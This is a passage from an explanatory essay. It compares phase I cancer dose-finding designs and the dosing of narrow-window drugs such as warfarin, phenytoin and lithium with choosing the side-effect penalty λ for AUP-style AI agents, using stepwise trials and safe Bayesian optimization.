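| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

A dose that severely harms 30% of all patients passes about half the time. A dose that severely harms half of them still passes about one time in six, and the next group then receives a higher dose.

Small groups also make trials stop too early. Suppose five doses have true rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, and the target is 30%. To choose the fourth dose, the trial has to pass the first four and fail the fifth, which happens only 24% of the time. It chooses a lower dose, or none, 69% of the time. If the target is 20%, it chooses the right dose 32% of the time. The rule does not change with the target. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* puts the rate the rule aims for at roughly 20%.

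Seeing no toxicity in three patients is weak evidence that a dose is safe. If the true rate of toxicity were 63%, all three patients would still avoid it 5% of the time. An adverse effect that occurs in 1% of patients has only a 6% chance of appearing in a group of six, so a phase I trial of this kind provides almost no information about rare harms.

The 3+3 rule has lasted partly because doctors can apply it without a computer and without assuming anything about the shape of the dose-response curve, except that toxicity rises with dose. But each decision uses only the results from patients at the current dose, even though results from earlier doses contain information about the same curve.

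### Continual reassessment

The continual reassessment method uses every patient's result in every decision. Before the trial, statisticians write down a guess at the toxicity rate for each dose, which they call a skeleton. A single unknown number, α, then makes the whole curve more or less toxic. As *Phase I dose-escalation oncology trials with sequential multiple schedules* gives it, the model is:

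toxicity rate at a dose = (prior guess for that dose)^exp(α)

If α is zero, the prior guesses are right. A positive α means every dose is safer than guessed, and a negative α means every dose is more toxic. After each group of patients, the statisticians update the probabilities of the different values of α. For each dose, they then average the toxicity rate over those values, and they give the next group the dose whose average is closest to the target.

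An invented trial shows the arithmetic. It has four doses, a target of 25%, and prior guesses of 4%, 9%, 25% and 49%. A real trial would let α take any value, but suppose there are only three possible curves, each equally likely at the start:

| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (exponent 0.5) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| As guessed (exponent 1) | 4% | 9% | 25% | 49% |
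| Mild (exponent 2) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6% | 24% |

The first estimate for each dose is the average of its column. Dose 3's estimate is nearest the target, but the researchers start at dose 2 to be careful. None of the first three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. This outcome had a 34% chance under the toxic curve, 75% under the guessed curve and 98% under the mild one, so the probabilities of the three curves change from one third each to 17%, 36% and 47%. Averaging the curves again with these weights gives the second row below, and the later rows follow the same way.

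| Results so far | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 13% | 27% | 48% | 2 |
| 0 of 3 at dose 2 | 5% | 9% | 20% | 41% | 3 |
| Then 2 of 3 at dose 3 | 12% | 20% | 37% | 59% | 2 |
| Then 0 of 3 at dose 2 | 9% | 15% | 32% | 54% | 3 |

Two toxicities at dose 3 raise the estimates for all four doses, including the two that nobody has taken. The trial goes back to dose 2, and after three more patients do well at that dose, it returns to dose 3. Under the 3+3 rule, the trial would have ended after the two toxicities, with dose 2 as its result.

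The prior guesses don't need to be accurate, but their spacing matters. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives the example of a skeleton with rates of 12%, 20%, 21%, 22% and 36%. Telling the three middle doses apart would be hard in a trial that used it. In a skeleton of 1%, 20%, 85%, 90% and 95%, with a target of 20%, the second dose looks right and the third looks far too toxic before anyone has taken either, so the trial would tend to stay at the second dose whatever the true rates were.

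### Interval designs and overdose control

Some hospitals would rather not run a statistical model after every group of patients. With the Bayesian optimal interval design, which Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan published in 2015, statisticians do the calculations before the trial and give doctors a table to follow. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* calls designs that use such a table "model-assisted."

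Doctors take the share of patients at the current dose who had a dose-limiting toxicity and compare it with two fixed boundaries. For a target of 30%, they raise the dose if the share is below about 24%, lower it if the share is above about 36%, and otherwise treat more patients at the same dose. Liu and Yuan chose the boundaries to minimize wrong moves when the true rate is equally likely to be on target, 40% below it or 40% above it (here 30%, 18% or 42%).

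| Patients with dose-limiting toxicity | 3+3 rule | Interval design, target 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Move up | Move up |
| 1 of 3 | Treat three more | Treat three more |
| 2 of 3 | Stop | Move down |
| 1 of 6 | Move up | Move up |
| 2 of 6 | Stop | Treat three more |
| 3 of 6 | Stop | Move down |

Under the interval design, a trial can continue past the point where the 3+3 rule would stop it, normally until researchers have treated a planned number of patients. They permanently exclude any dose that is very likely to be too toxic. At the end, statisticians combine the results from all doses, assuming that a higher dose is never safer, and choose the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is nearest the target. Researchers can set the target at 20% or 30%, for example, and the boundaries change accordingly.

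Choosing the dose nearest the target treats an overdose and an underdose of the same size as equally bad. In the invented trial, continual reassessment went back to a dose that had just harmed two patients out of three, because its estimated risk of 32% was closer to the 25% target than the alternative's 15%. Many doctors would object to that choice. Escalation with overdose control, which James Babb, André Rogatko and Shelemyahu Zacks proposed in 1998, limits the probability that the next dose is above the maximum tolerated dose. The limit is often 25%, and patients get the highest dose that meets it.

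After the two toxicities at dose 3 in the same trial, overdose control would have dropped to dose 1, while continual reassessment chose dose 2. Dose 2 had a 52% chance of being an overdose, because that was the probability of the toxic curve, under which dose 2 harms 30% of patients, more than the target. At dose 1, the next patients would have been less likely to suffer toxicity but more likely to receive a dose too weak to help them.

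In *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (2016), James, Symeonides and colleagues compared the 3+3 rule with six versions of continual reassessment, each with a different skeleton. They applied all seven methods to data from a real trial of AZD3514, an experimental cancer drug. Every method found the correct maximum tolerated dose, but the 3+3 rule assigned six patients to doses that were too low and six to doses that were too toxic. The same researchers report in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* (2021) that all six versions put fewer patients on such doses.

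This comparison favors continual reassessment, but it used only one drug and left out interval designs and overdose control. One trial also can't show how often each method would find the right dose. To estimate that, researchers simulate thousands of trials in which they set the true toxicity rates.

### When the highest tolerable dose is too high

All of these designs are meant to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and none tests whether that dose works better than a lower one. This approach made sense for traditional chemotherapy, which tends to kill more cancer cells at higher doses. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) adds that patients and doctors accepted severe toxicity because they had no effective alternative.

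Many newer cancer drugs block a particular molecule that the tumor depends on. Once a drug has blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose can do little more against the tumor but may still cause more adverse effects elsewhere. In an invented example, the benefit levels off while toxicity keeps rising:

| Daily dose | Patients whose tumors shrink | Patients with dose-limiting toxicity |
|---|---|---|
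| 50 mg | 33% | 0.6% |
| 100 mg | 40% | 2.5% |
| 200 mg | 44% | 9% |
| 400 mg | 47% | 29% |

A phase I trial with a target rate of 30% for dose-limiting toxicity should choose 400 mg. Compared with 200 mg, that dose shrinks tumors in 3 more patients out of 100 and causes dose-limiting toxicity in 20 more.

The real difference could be even less favorable to the higher dose. Phase I trials often judge toxicity over a few weeks, but patients may take these drugs for years. Diarrhea that doctors grade as mild or moderate can become unbearable over that time, and a patient who stops taking the drug loses its benefit. Manju George, a cancer survivor, said at a meeting in October 2025, "If patients can't live on the dose, they won't stay on the drug." The American Association for Cancer Research's *What Is a 'Tolerable' Dose?* (2025) reports on the discussion.

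The FDA launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. Its 2024 guidance recommends that they compare several doses before approval, preferably in randomized trials, and measure both tumor response and tolerability. It also recommends counting how many patients interrupt treatment, reduce the dose or quit. The FDA wants this done early because many patients may otherwise take too high a dose after approval before their doctors adjust it, and because trials of lower doses are harder to complete once a drug is on the market.

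These comparisons don't have to prove that one dose is more effective than another, or that two are equally effective. Either would be hard to prove. In the invented example, a trial would need about 60 patients per dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in toxicity between 200 mg and 400 mg, and several thousand to have the same chance of detecting the difference in tumor response. A trial of practical size can therefore show that the lower dose is easier to tolerate without ruling out a small loss of benefit.

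That possible loss worries some developers, since patients can die if the dose of a cancer drug is too low. Participants at the 2025 meeting also feared that regulators would demand "false precision" about the best dose, and that small companies could not afford the extra trials. The oncologist Mark Kris raised the more basic problem that "tolerable" has no accepted definition. Researchers often count grade 2 adverse effects as tolerable, but that grade includes vomiting and up to six extra bowel movements a day. Kris argued that researchers can find out whether a patient can tolerate a treatment only by asking the patient.

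For some drugs, the usual dose may be too low. At the meeting, Frank Lin of the US National Cancer Institute made this case for radionuclides, which deliver radiation to tumors from inside the body. Doctors had taken the dose limits for healthy organs from external radiotherapy, and those limits may not apply to radionuclides. Few patients on radionuclides have side effects severe enough to limit the dose. Lin thought higher doses might work better, but warned against raising them in patients with a long life expectancy, because radiation can cause harm many years later.

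## Could a penalty be set by a stepwise trial?

A designer can start with λ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it in steps, much as a phase I trial starts with a dose too small to harm anyone. Turner and colleagues outlined this approach in 2019, but didn't say how far to lower λ each time, how long to test each value, or what harm should stop the trial. Drug researchers settle these questions before they treat anyone, and a designer could do the same.

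### A protocol for lowering λ

The following protocol adapts the drug designs. It is an illustration, not an established procedure.

1. Before the trial, write down which harm counts, what violation rate is acceptable, how much work the agent must do, and how many tasks it will get at each λ.
2. Start at a λ that keeps the agent idle.
3. Give the agent one task and wait for any harm to appear, then give it the rest.
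4. If the violation rate is too high, go back to the previous λ and stop.
5. If the violation rate is acceptable but the agent does too little work, divide λ by a fixed number and return to step 3.
6. If the violation rate is acceptable and the agent does enough work, stop.

The starting value doesn't have to be enormous. In the small worlds where AUP agents earned 1 point for finishing, any λ above 1 kept them from finishing. But starting with an idle agent is safe only if doing nothing is safe, which isn't the case when the agent is already driving a car.

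The number of tasks matters because a few harmless runs prove little. The invented agent from earlier causes harm in 4% of tasks at λ = 1 and in 10% at λ = 0.3. Suppose the acceptable rate is 5%, and the designer runs 200 tasks at each value and rejects a value if the agent causes harm in more than 10 of them. This trial has an 82% chance of correctly accepting λ = 1 and a less than 1% chance of wrongly accepting λ = 0.3. The 3+3 rule, which is meant for much higher rates of harm, would have a 91% chance of accepting λ = 0.3.

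Going back a step helps only if the first harm is minor, like a broken vase. Step 4 comes too late to undo a catastrophe, so the steps have to be small enough to prevent one.

### How large can the steps be?

The earlier point about halving holds for any step size: if the designer divides λ by the same number k each time, the trial can't jump over a working range whose ratio is at least k. Consider the last setting above the upper limit. The next setting is k times smaller, so:

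next setting > upper limit / k ≥ upper limit / range ratio = lower limit

The next setting is therefore above the lower limit. It is also at or below the upper limit, because the previous setting was the last one above that limit.

In the three-plan example, a catastrophe with an impact of 10 gave a working range from 0.044 to 0.6. Halving λ from 10 gives 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and then 0.31, which is inside the range. If the catastrophe has an impact of 2, the range is only 0.4 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. The same sequence then misses the range, going from 0.625, where the agent is idle, to 0.31, where it causes the catastrophe. Starting at 9 would instead give 0.56, which is inside the range. With this range, halving succeeds from about 58% of starting points, if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

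Dividing λ by 1.5 at each step can't miss this range, and from λ = 10 it reaches 0.59 on the seventh step. Smaller steps are less likely to skip a narrower range, but they take longer. At 200 tasks per setting, getting from 10 to below 0.6 takes 1,000 tasks by halving (5 steps) and 6,000 tasks by dividing by 1.1 (30 steps).

Cancer trials often compromise by making the steps smaller as the dose rises. Their usual increases correspond to dividing λ by 2, 1.67, 1.5, 1.4 and then by 1.33 at each later step, which takes λ from 10 to 0.45 in eight steps. The early steps are still large enough to skip over a narrow range, so the designer needs a rough idea of where the range is.

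The designer also must know a minimum range ratio before the trial, and an idle agent provides no evidence about it. One source is TurnTrout's theorem, which guaranteed a ratio of at least 4.5 in the earlier example from four estimates of impact and utility. Dividing the penalty by 2 or by 4 at each step would be safe there.

Even a correct minimum guarantees only that the trial will reach the working range, and the next step could leave it. If the designer knows only that the ratio is at least 2, and a catastrophe is possible, the trial should end at the first setting where the agent does acceptable work. Looking for a better setting requires either more knowledge or a harm mild enough to risk.

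### Using every result

The protocol wastes information because it uses each result only to decide what to do next. In drug trials, continual reassessment avoids this waste by fitting one curve to all the results. Engineers use a similar method, safe Bayesian optimization, to tune robots and other machines. It fits a curve to the results so far, estimates the curve's uncertainty at each untested setting, and tests only settings that are very likely to be safe.

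Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, treat drug dosing and adjusting how cautiously a robot works as the same mathematical problem. In both cases harm rises steadily with one variable, and they assume that its lowest value is safe, but not that benefit rises steadily too. Permitted impact could be such a variable, with an idle agent at zero. But harm doesn't always rise steadily as the penalty is relaxed. In SafeLife's prune-spawn task, agents with a moderate penalty did far more damage to yellow patterns than agents with none.

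The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts from at least one setting that is known to be safe and uses it to show that nearby settings are safe too. Written in terms of harm, it accepts a new setting b if, for some setting a that it already accepts:

highest plausible harm at a + L × distance from a to b ≤ harm limit

L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which harm can change as the setting changes. Suppose the limit is a violation rate of 10%, and the rate can rise by at most 4 percentage points each time λ halves. If tests at λ = 10 show that the rate there is at most 2%, there are 8 points to spare, enough for two halvings. SafeOpt then accepts everything down to λ = 2.5. An invented trial might continue like this:

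| λ tested | Highest plausible violation rate | Lowest λ now accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 3% | 0.74 |
| 0.74 | 6% | 0.37 |
| 0.37 | 9% | 0.31 |

The steps are large while harm is far below the limit and small close to it, whereas the fixed protocol takes equal steps everywhere. This trial always tests the lowest accepted value, while SafeOpt considers both settings that might be the best and settings that might show more of the range to be safe, and tests the one it is least certain about. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) points out that with one parameter, the accepted settings always form an interval, which can grow only at its ends.

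In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real four-rotor drone. They started with a controller that was safe but flew poorly, and the algorithm improved it without any failures during the experiments. They counted a setting as unsafe if its performance fell below a fixed level. That definition would not work for λ, because an idle agent performs worst and would be counted as unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the algorithm to measure safety separately from performance, as a trial of λ would have to.

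### When behavior jumps

A single agent's behavior on a single task may not change smoothly with λ. In the three-plan example with a catastrophe of impact 1.5, the agent is idle at any λ above 0.67 and causes the catastrophe at any λ below it, a jump that no finite L describes. Tests at 0.74 would show no harm. With the L from the table, SafeOpt would then accept values well below 0.67, and its next test could cause the catastrophe.

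The violation rate across many different tasks can still be smooth. Each task has its own λ at which the agent switches to a harmful plan, so the rate rises gradually as more tasks reach their switching points. Dose-response curves are smooth for a similar reason, since patients differ in the dose that harms them. Averaging across tasks doesn't help if most tasks switch at nearly the same λ, or if a single task allows a harm so severe that it must never happen.

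A failed test can also leave nothing to measure. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, describe this problem in machines that crash or that an operator has to stop. A simple remedy is to record a fixed bad score for each crash. However, the usual model assumes a smooth curve, so the score has to blend smoothly with the results of nearby successful runs. Choosing such a score may take a lot of expert knowledge.

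### How safe is safe Bayesian optimization?

SafeOpt can violate its safety limit even when the true curve is smooth. In an experiment in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on a smooth random curve, each time from a random safe starting point. Its value of L was 10% higher than the curve's steepest slope, so that input was correct. It still tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs, or 29%.

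The fault was in the algorithm's measure of uncertainty. SafeOpt takes its best estimate of the curve and adds a margin of β standard deviations on each side. The theory gives a formula for β, but the resulting margins are often too wide to be practical, so programmers usually set β to a constant such as 2, the value Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their drone. Stenger and colleagues note that such shortcuts often invalidate the guarantees but may still make the algorithm usefully cautious.

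In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that a better formula for β kept SafeOpt safe in further experiments. But the formula requires an upper bound on the curve's norm, a number that reflects how complicated the curve is. They know of no way to derive that bound from ordinary engineering knowledge, and a wrong bound led to significant safety violations.

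Their alternative, LoSBO, needs only L and a limit on how wrong any measurement can be. Engineers can sometimes get both from physics or detailed simulations, but both are harder to get for λ. Nobody has a theory of how fast an agent's violation rate can change, and estimating L from tests is circular, because those tests would already have to be safe. Measurement error is also hard to limit, because 200 tasks could all go well by chance at a setting that usually causes harm. This is extremely unlikely, but LoSBO requires a limit that the error can never exceed.

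Later work has improved the guarantees but still requires prior knowledge. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers more kinds of measurement error, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) offers a safety guarantee for every step. Both need a starting set of safe settings. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some prior knowledge is unavoidable because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the unknown system behaves.

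*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method closer to what a trial of λ needs, because it permits violations up to a chosen rate. When confidence that a new option is acceptable is too low, the method returns to the usual treatment. In experiments, it kept violations below the chosen rate, and only a few of the violations it predicted were real. With more tolerance, it returned to the usual treatment less often and found better options. In a trial of λ, the designer could return to the last value that had passed.

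### Trials in a simulator and in the world

The stepwise trial is for agents that can do real damage. A designer working in a simulator doesn't need this caution and can try λ = 0 first, even if the agent wrecks every pattern on the board. Simulated runs still take computing time. When Turner and colleagues compared four values of λ in SafeLife, they trained five agents per value on each of three sets of levels. At about 8 hours of graphics-processor time per agent, the 60 agents would have needed about 480 hours.

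Stenger and colleagues describe ways to combine fast but less accurate tests in a simulator with slower, accurate tests on the real machine. A designer could estimate the working range in a simulator, then multiply its lower limit by a safety factor to get the starting λ for the real trial, much as drug researchers divide an animal dose by 10. If the simulated lower limit is 0.044, a safety factor of 10 gives a starting value of 0.44. The agent would still work at that value if its upper limit is 0.6. If the working range were narrower than tenfold, the agent would probably be idle at first, and the designer would have to lower λ.

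How cautious the real trial should be depends on the possible harm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* contrasts a crash that destroys a robot with one that only spoils a test run. SafeOpt is meant for the first kind. When crashes do little damage, allowing a few of them permits bolder tests and can lead to a better final setting. Some methods set a limit on failures in advance. For example, a designer might accept three broken vases in a test room but no deleted customer records.

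### Why training raises λ instead

In both SafeLife studies, λ rose during training so that agents could learn the task before side effects were heavily penalized. This is the opposite of the order proposed here. Turner and colleagues used the first 1.1 million of 5 million training steps to prepare the penalty, then raised λ over the remaining 3.9 million.

An agent trained in the opposite order would first learn to do nothing. It would then rarely try the actions that earn rewards, so it might stay idle even after λ had fallen into the working range. The designer would conclude that λ was still too high and lower it further. In *TherapyGym*, training was unstable at the higher penalties for a related reason. Those penalties often made the total reward negative early on, which left the chatbot too little freedom to explore.

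The two orders are compatible because the designer raises λ while training each agent and lowers it when choosing among trained agents. For each value in the trial, the designer can train a new agent in a simulator, raising λ gradually to that value, and then test the finished agent in the world. The training shouldn't happen in the world because, as Turner and colleagues warn, an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns. An agent that plans its actions with a ready-made model of the world doesn't need retraining, so the designer can just change λ.

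### Which setting should the trial look for?

For an agent, the counterpart of the maximum tolerated dose is the lowest λ that keeps harm within the limit. As with cancer drugs, a slightly more cautious setting may work almost as well and do much less harm. For the invented agent from earlier, raising λ has these effects per 100 tasks:

| Change in λ | Violations prevented | Completed tasks lost | Tasks lost per violation prevented |
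|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.8 | 40 | 50 |

With a harm limit of 10%, the least restrictive tolerable setting is λ = 0.3. That setting gives the best balance only if a violation is hardly worse than an unfinished task. A designer who considers a violation as bad as two unfinished tasks should choose λ = 1, and one who considers it as bad as ten should choose λ = 3.

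Wainwright and Eckersley judged λ = 1.0 a good compromise for SafeLife's two tasks on still boards, although they called the agents' safety there "still quite poor." They added that no single penalty was clearly best, because a stronger penalty almost always reduced performance.

To find the best balance, the designer must decide how many lost tasks a violation is worth, and to find the least restrictive setting, the designer must set a harm limit. Stenger and colleagues describe a way to postpone both decisions. The designer finds every setting that no other setting beats on both work and harm, then chooses among them after seeing the results. All four settings compared above would qualify. This is easy in a simulator, but in the real world it means testing λ = 0.3 and accepting about 20 violations in 200 tasks, even if the designer then chooses λ = 3.

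## Why does the right setting differ between patients, and between agents?

A stepwise trial finds a setting that suits the patients or tasks tested. Another patient may need a fifth of that dose, or three times as much. Doctors can usually ignore such differences if a drug has a wide window, because one standard dose falls inside almost every patient's window. If the window is narrow, they have to find each patient's dose separately.

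### Drugs with a narrow window

The FDA's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* defines such drugs as those for which a small difference in dose or blood concentration can make treatment fail or cause life-threatening or disabling adverse effects. An older US regulation, which the FDA has quoted in a letter, requires the toxic concentration to be less than twice the effective one, or the median lethal dose to be less than twice the median effective dose. Dahmane, Gobburu and Ivaturi, in *Pharmacometric Approach To Define Narrow Therapeutic Index (NTI) Drugs*, propose a therapeutic index of 3 or less as the cutoff. By either numerical cutoff, the SafeLife task with a range ratio of 1.3 has a narrow window, and the robot with the vase, at 81, does not.

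In *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, Jiang compares several epilepsy drugs. Too little phenytoin or lamotrigine can lead to serious treatment failure. But phenytoin becomes toxic at only about 2.7 times its effective level, compared with 10 times for lamotrigine. Of the two, the FDA counts only phenytoin as a narrow-window drug.

With most narrow-window drugs, the same dose also tends to produce a similar level each time the same person takes it, even though it may produce very different levels in different people. Monitoring depends on this consistency. A doctor can use the level measured this month to choose next month's dose, which would be much harder if a patient's level varied while the dose stayed the same.

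### Warfarin

Warfarin slows clotting by blocking an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the liver needs to make several clotting factors. The VKORC1 gene carries the instructions for this enzyme, and the CYP2C9 gene carries those for the enzyme that breaks down the more active form of warfarin.

Common variants of both genes change the dose a person needs. One variant of CYP2C9 cuts the enzyme's activity by 80%, according to *Warfarin Dosing in a Patient with CYP2C9∗3∗3 and VKORC1-1639 AA Genotypes*. *The impact of CYP2C9, VKORC1, and CYP4F2 polymorphisms on warfarin dose requirement* found that, in a group of Saudi patients, the median dose was 7.25 mg a day for those with two copies of one form of VKORC1 and 3.5 mg for those with two copies of the other.

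Age, weight, smoking and other illnesses matter too. Eating more vitamin K, such as from leafy greens, weakens warfarin, and some antibiotics strengthen it by slowing its breakdown. The dose people need ranges from 1 to 20 mg a day, according to *Warfarin Anticoagulant Therapy*. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) describes a population in which 46.2% needed either 3 mg a day or less, or 7 mg or more. A standard dose of 5 mg would be at least two-thirds too high or over a quarter too low for each of these people.

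Doctors therefore adjust the dose using the international normalized ratio (INR), which compares the patient's clotting time with a normal one. An INR of 1 is normal, and the usual target on warfarin is 2 to 3. The INR measures the drug's effect, not its concentration, so it reflects the combined influence of genes, diet and other drugs, and the doctor can correct the dose without knowing which of these factors made it wrong.

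### Phenytoin

Phenytoin prevents seizures at blood concentrations above about 10 mg/L and becomes toxic above about 20 mg/L, according to *Role of pharmacogenomics for prevention of hypersensitivity reactions*. The enzymes that break it down are already working near capacity in this range. The Michaelis-Menten formula describes what happens when the patient takes in as much each day as the body breaks down:

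daily dose = Vmax × C / (Km + C)

C is the steady concentration, Vmax is the most the body can break down in a day, and Km is the concentration at which it works at half that rate. Solving for C gives:

C = Km × daily dose / (Vmax − daily dose)

Suppose, with assumed values, that a patient has a Vmax of 400 mg a day and a Km of 4 mg/L.

| Daily dose | Steady concentration |
|---|---|
| 250 mg | 6.7 mg/L |
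| 300 mg | 12 mg/L |
| 350 mg | 28 mg/L |
| 375 mg | 60 mg/L |

Raising this patient's dose from 300 to 350 mg a day, an increase of 17%, more than doubles the concentration in the blood and takes it well past the toxic level. At 400 mg a day or more, the concentration never levels off. The patient needs 286 mg a day to reach 10 mg/L and 333 mg to reach 20 mg/L, so the top of the therapeutic window is twice the bottom in concentration but only 1.17 times the bottom in dose.

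Small differences between patients have an equally large effect. *Update on the Genetic Polymorphisms of Drug-Metabolizing Enzymes in Antiepileptic Drug Therapy* reports that British patients with one defective copy of CYP2C9 needed about 13% less phenytoin, and those with two needed 30% less. If the 13% reduction is due to a Vmax that is 13% lower, a patient with one defective copy would have a concentration of 25 mg/L on 300 mg a day, compared with 12 mg/L for the patient in the table.

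Doctors measure phenytoin levels for this reason, but measuring them doesn't guarantee a good result. *Therapeutic drug monitoring of antiepileptic drugs in the West Bank, Palestine* reports that over 25 years in one laboratory network, only 31.0% of phenytoin measurements were in the usual range and 56.8% were below it. The records don't show whether the cause was low doses, missed doses, the timing of the blood test or something else. Timing matters because the body clears phenytoin more slowly at higher doses. *Antiepileptic drugs in critically ill patients* gives a half-life of 7 to 40 hours, so a test soon after a dose increase can miss most of the rise.

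### Lithium

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is another of the narrow-window drugs that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, list. The usual target is about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per liter, and signs of poisoning often appear above 1.5. The kidneys remove nearly all of it, so its average level depends on two things:

level = daily dose / amount of blood the kidneys clear of lithium per day

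If the kidneys clear half as much lithium, the same dose raises a patient's level from 0.8 to 1.6. Clearance can fall gradually as the kidneys age, or within days if the patient becomes dehydrated or starts taking ibuprofen. Doctors therefore keep testing lithium levels and kidney function even in patients who have taken the same dose for years. Correcting the level is simpler than for phenytoin, because halving the lithium dose halves the level.

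### Does it help to predict the dose?

A genetic test before the first tablet should help if genes account for much of the variation in warfarin doses. *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* reports that the two genes and ordinary clinical traits together explain nearly 60% of the variation. But predictions are poor for the patients who need them most. The 2009 formula with genetic data recognized 49% of patients who needed an unusually low dose and 25% of those who needed an unusually high one. Without genetic data, it recognized 33% and 7%.

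Two randomized trials in 2013 tested whether using genetic data to set warfarin doses helps patients, and their results differed. The COAG trial, reported in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013), assigned 1,015 American patients to doses based on clinical traits, with or without genetic data, for the first five days. Over the first four weeks, patients' INR was in the target range 45.2% of the time with genetic data and 45.4% without. The EU-PACT trial, reported in *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin* (Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues, 2013), followed 455 patients for 12 weeks and found that their INR was in range 67.4% of the time with genetic data and 60.3% without.

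*Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* points out that EU-PACT compared genetic dosing with a fixed schedule, while COAG compared it with a formula that already included clinical traits. COAG's patients were also more diverse. Its Black patients spent 35.2% of the time in range with genetic dosing, compared with 43.5% with the clinical formula. Kimmel and colleagues say this could be chance, though they had planned the comparison and expected a difference. They tested for only two variants of CYP2C9, and several others that slow warfarin's breakdown occur mainly in people of African ancestry.

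Later results are also mixed. *Pharmacogenetics-Based versus Conventional Dosing of Warfarin*, which pooled nine trials, found that genetic dosing kept patients in range for 5.6 percentage points more of the time than fixed doses did, but had no clear advantage over more flexible methods. In *A Randomized Trial of Pharmacogenetic Warfarin Dosing in Naïve Patients*, doctors in the comparison group predicted the dose from each patient's early clotting response. The two groups spent 52% and 53% of the time in range.

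The best evidence for genetic dosing comes from Gage, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of genotype-guided warfarin dosing on clinical events and anticoagulation control*. They studied about 1,600 people aged 65 or older who were having a hip or knee replaced. When the warfarin dose was based on clinical traits alone, 14.7% had major bleeding, a blood clot or an INR of at least 4. Adding genetic data lowered this to 10.8%, which spared about one patient in 26. Most of the difference was in high INRs, which are a warning sign rather than an injury. Major bleeding fell from eight cases to two, too few to be sure of the effect.

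A good prediction probably helps so little because measurement soon replaces it. In COAG, the genetic formula explained 48% of the variation in patients' eventual doses at the start and 69% after a revision on day 4 or 5. From then on, doctors adjusted doses in both groups by INR, so patients who started on the wrong dose didn't stay on it for long. The prediction matters most before the first measurements come in, when an overdose can already cause bleeding.

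### The size of the task

Someone choosing λ for a new agent can also predict the working range or measure it. Measuring is easy enough in a simulator that a poor prediction wastes only computing time. A prediction is more useful for the first trial in the real world, and it requires knowing what shifts the working range.

The effect of the reward's scale is the easiest to predict, because both limits rise in proportion to the scale. Adding the same number of points to every reward has no effect in the basic setup that Turner and colleagues analyze, because it doesn't change how the options compare.

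The scale can also change without anyone noticing. Suppose the robot from the first example has to move ten boxes past ten vases, instead of one box past one vase, and the designer still caps the total reward at 1. Each box is now worth a tenth as much, but each broken vase has the same impact as before. The working range for λ falls from 0.22–18 to 0.022–1.8. At λ = 2, the robot takes the detour when it has one box but never moves when it has ten.

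### AUP's scale term as dosing by body weight

Doctors prescribe some drugs in milligrams per kilogram, which corrects for a patient's size but not for genes, kidney function or other drugs the patient takes. AUP's scale term makes a similar correction. It divides the penalty by the total the agent could still earn from its auxiliary goals if it did nothing now.

The scale term corrects for the units of the auxiliary rewards and, roughly, for the number of goals. An agent with 30 goals has about six times the total penalty of an agent with five, but its scale term is also about six times as large.

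The scale term doesn't correct for the units of the task reward, or for points added to an auxiliary reward at every step. Suppose an agent could earn 125 points toward an auxiliary goal by doing nothing now, but only 100 after a certain action. The penalty is the difference, 25, and dividing it by the scale term of 125 gives 0.2. If the designer adds one point per step to the auxiliary reward, both totals rise by 250 at Turner and colleagues' default settings. The penalty is still 25, but the scale term is now 375, so the scaled penalty falls to 0.067. λ would have to triple to have the same effect, even though the auxiliary goal hasn't changed.

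To avoid this problem, the designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action, an alternative Turner and colleagues mention. The added points then cancel out of both penalties. But the designer has to find an action that is mild in every situation and still has some impact, since dividing by zero is impossible.

The strength of a given λ also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. When Turner and colleagues made later rewards count for much less, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, and the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving. The scale term did not remove this effect.

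Turner and colleagues dropped the scale term in SafeLife and used different penalty coefficients (λ) for two versions of AUP. In one, the auxiliary reward came from a trained network, and λ rose to 0.1. In the other, the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of a simplified picture of the board, and the listed λ was 0.001. The hundredfold difference probably reflects the size of the auxiliary rewards more than any difference in caution.

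### Baselines and chance

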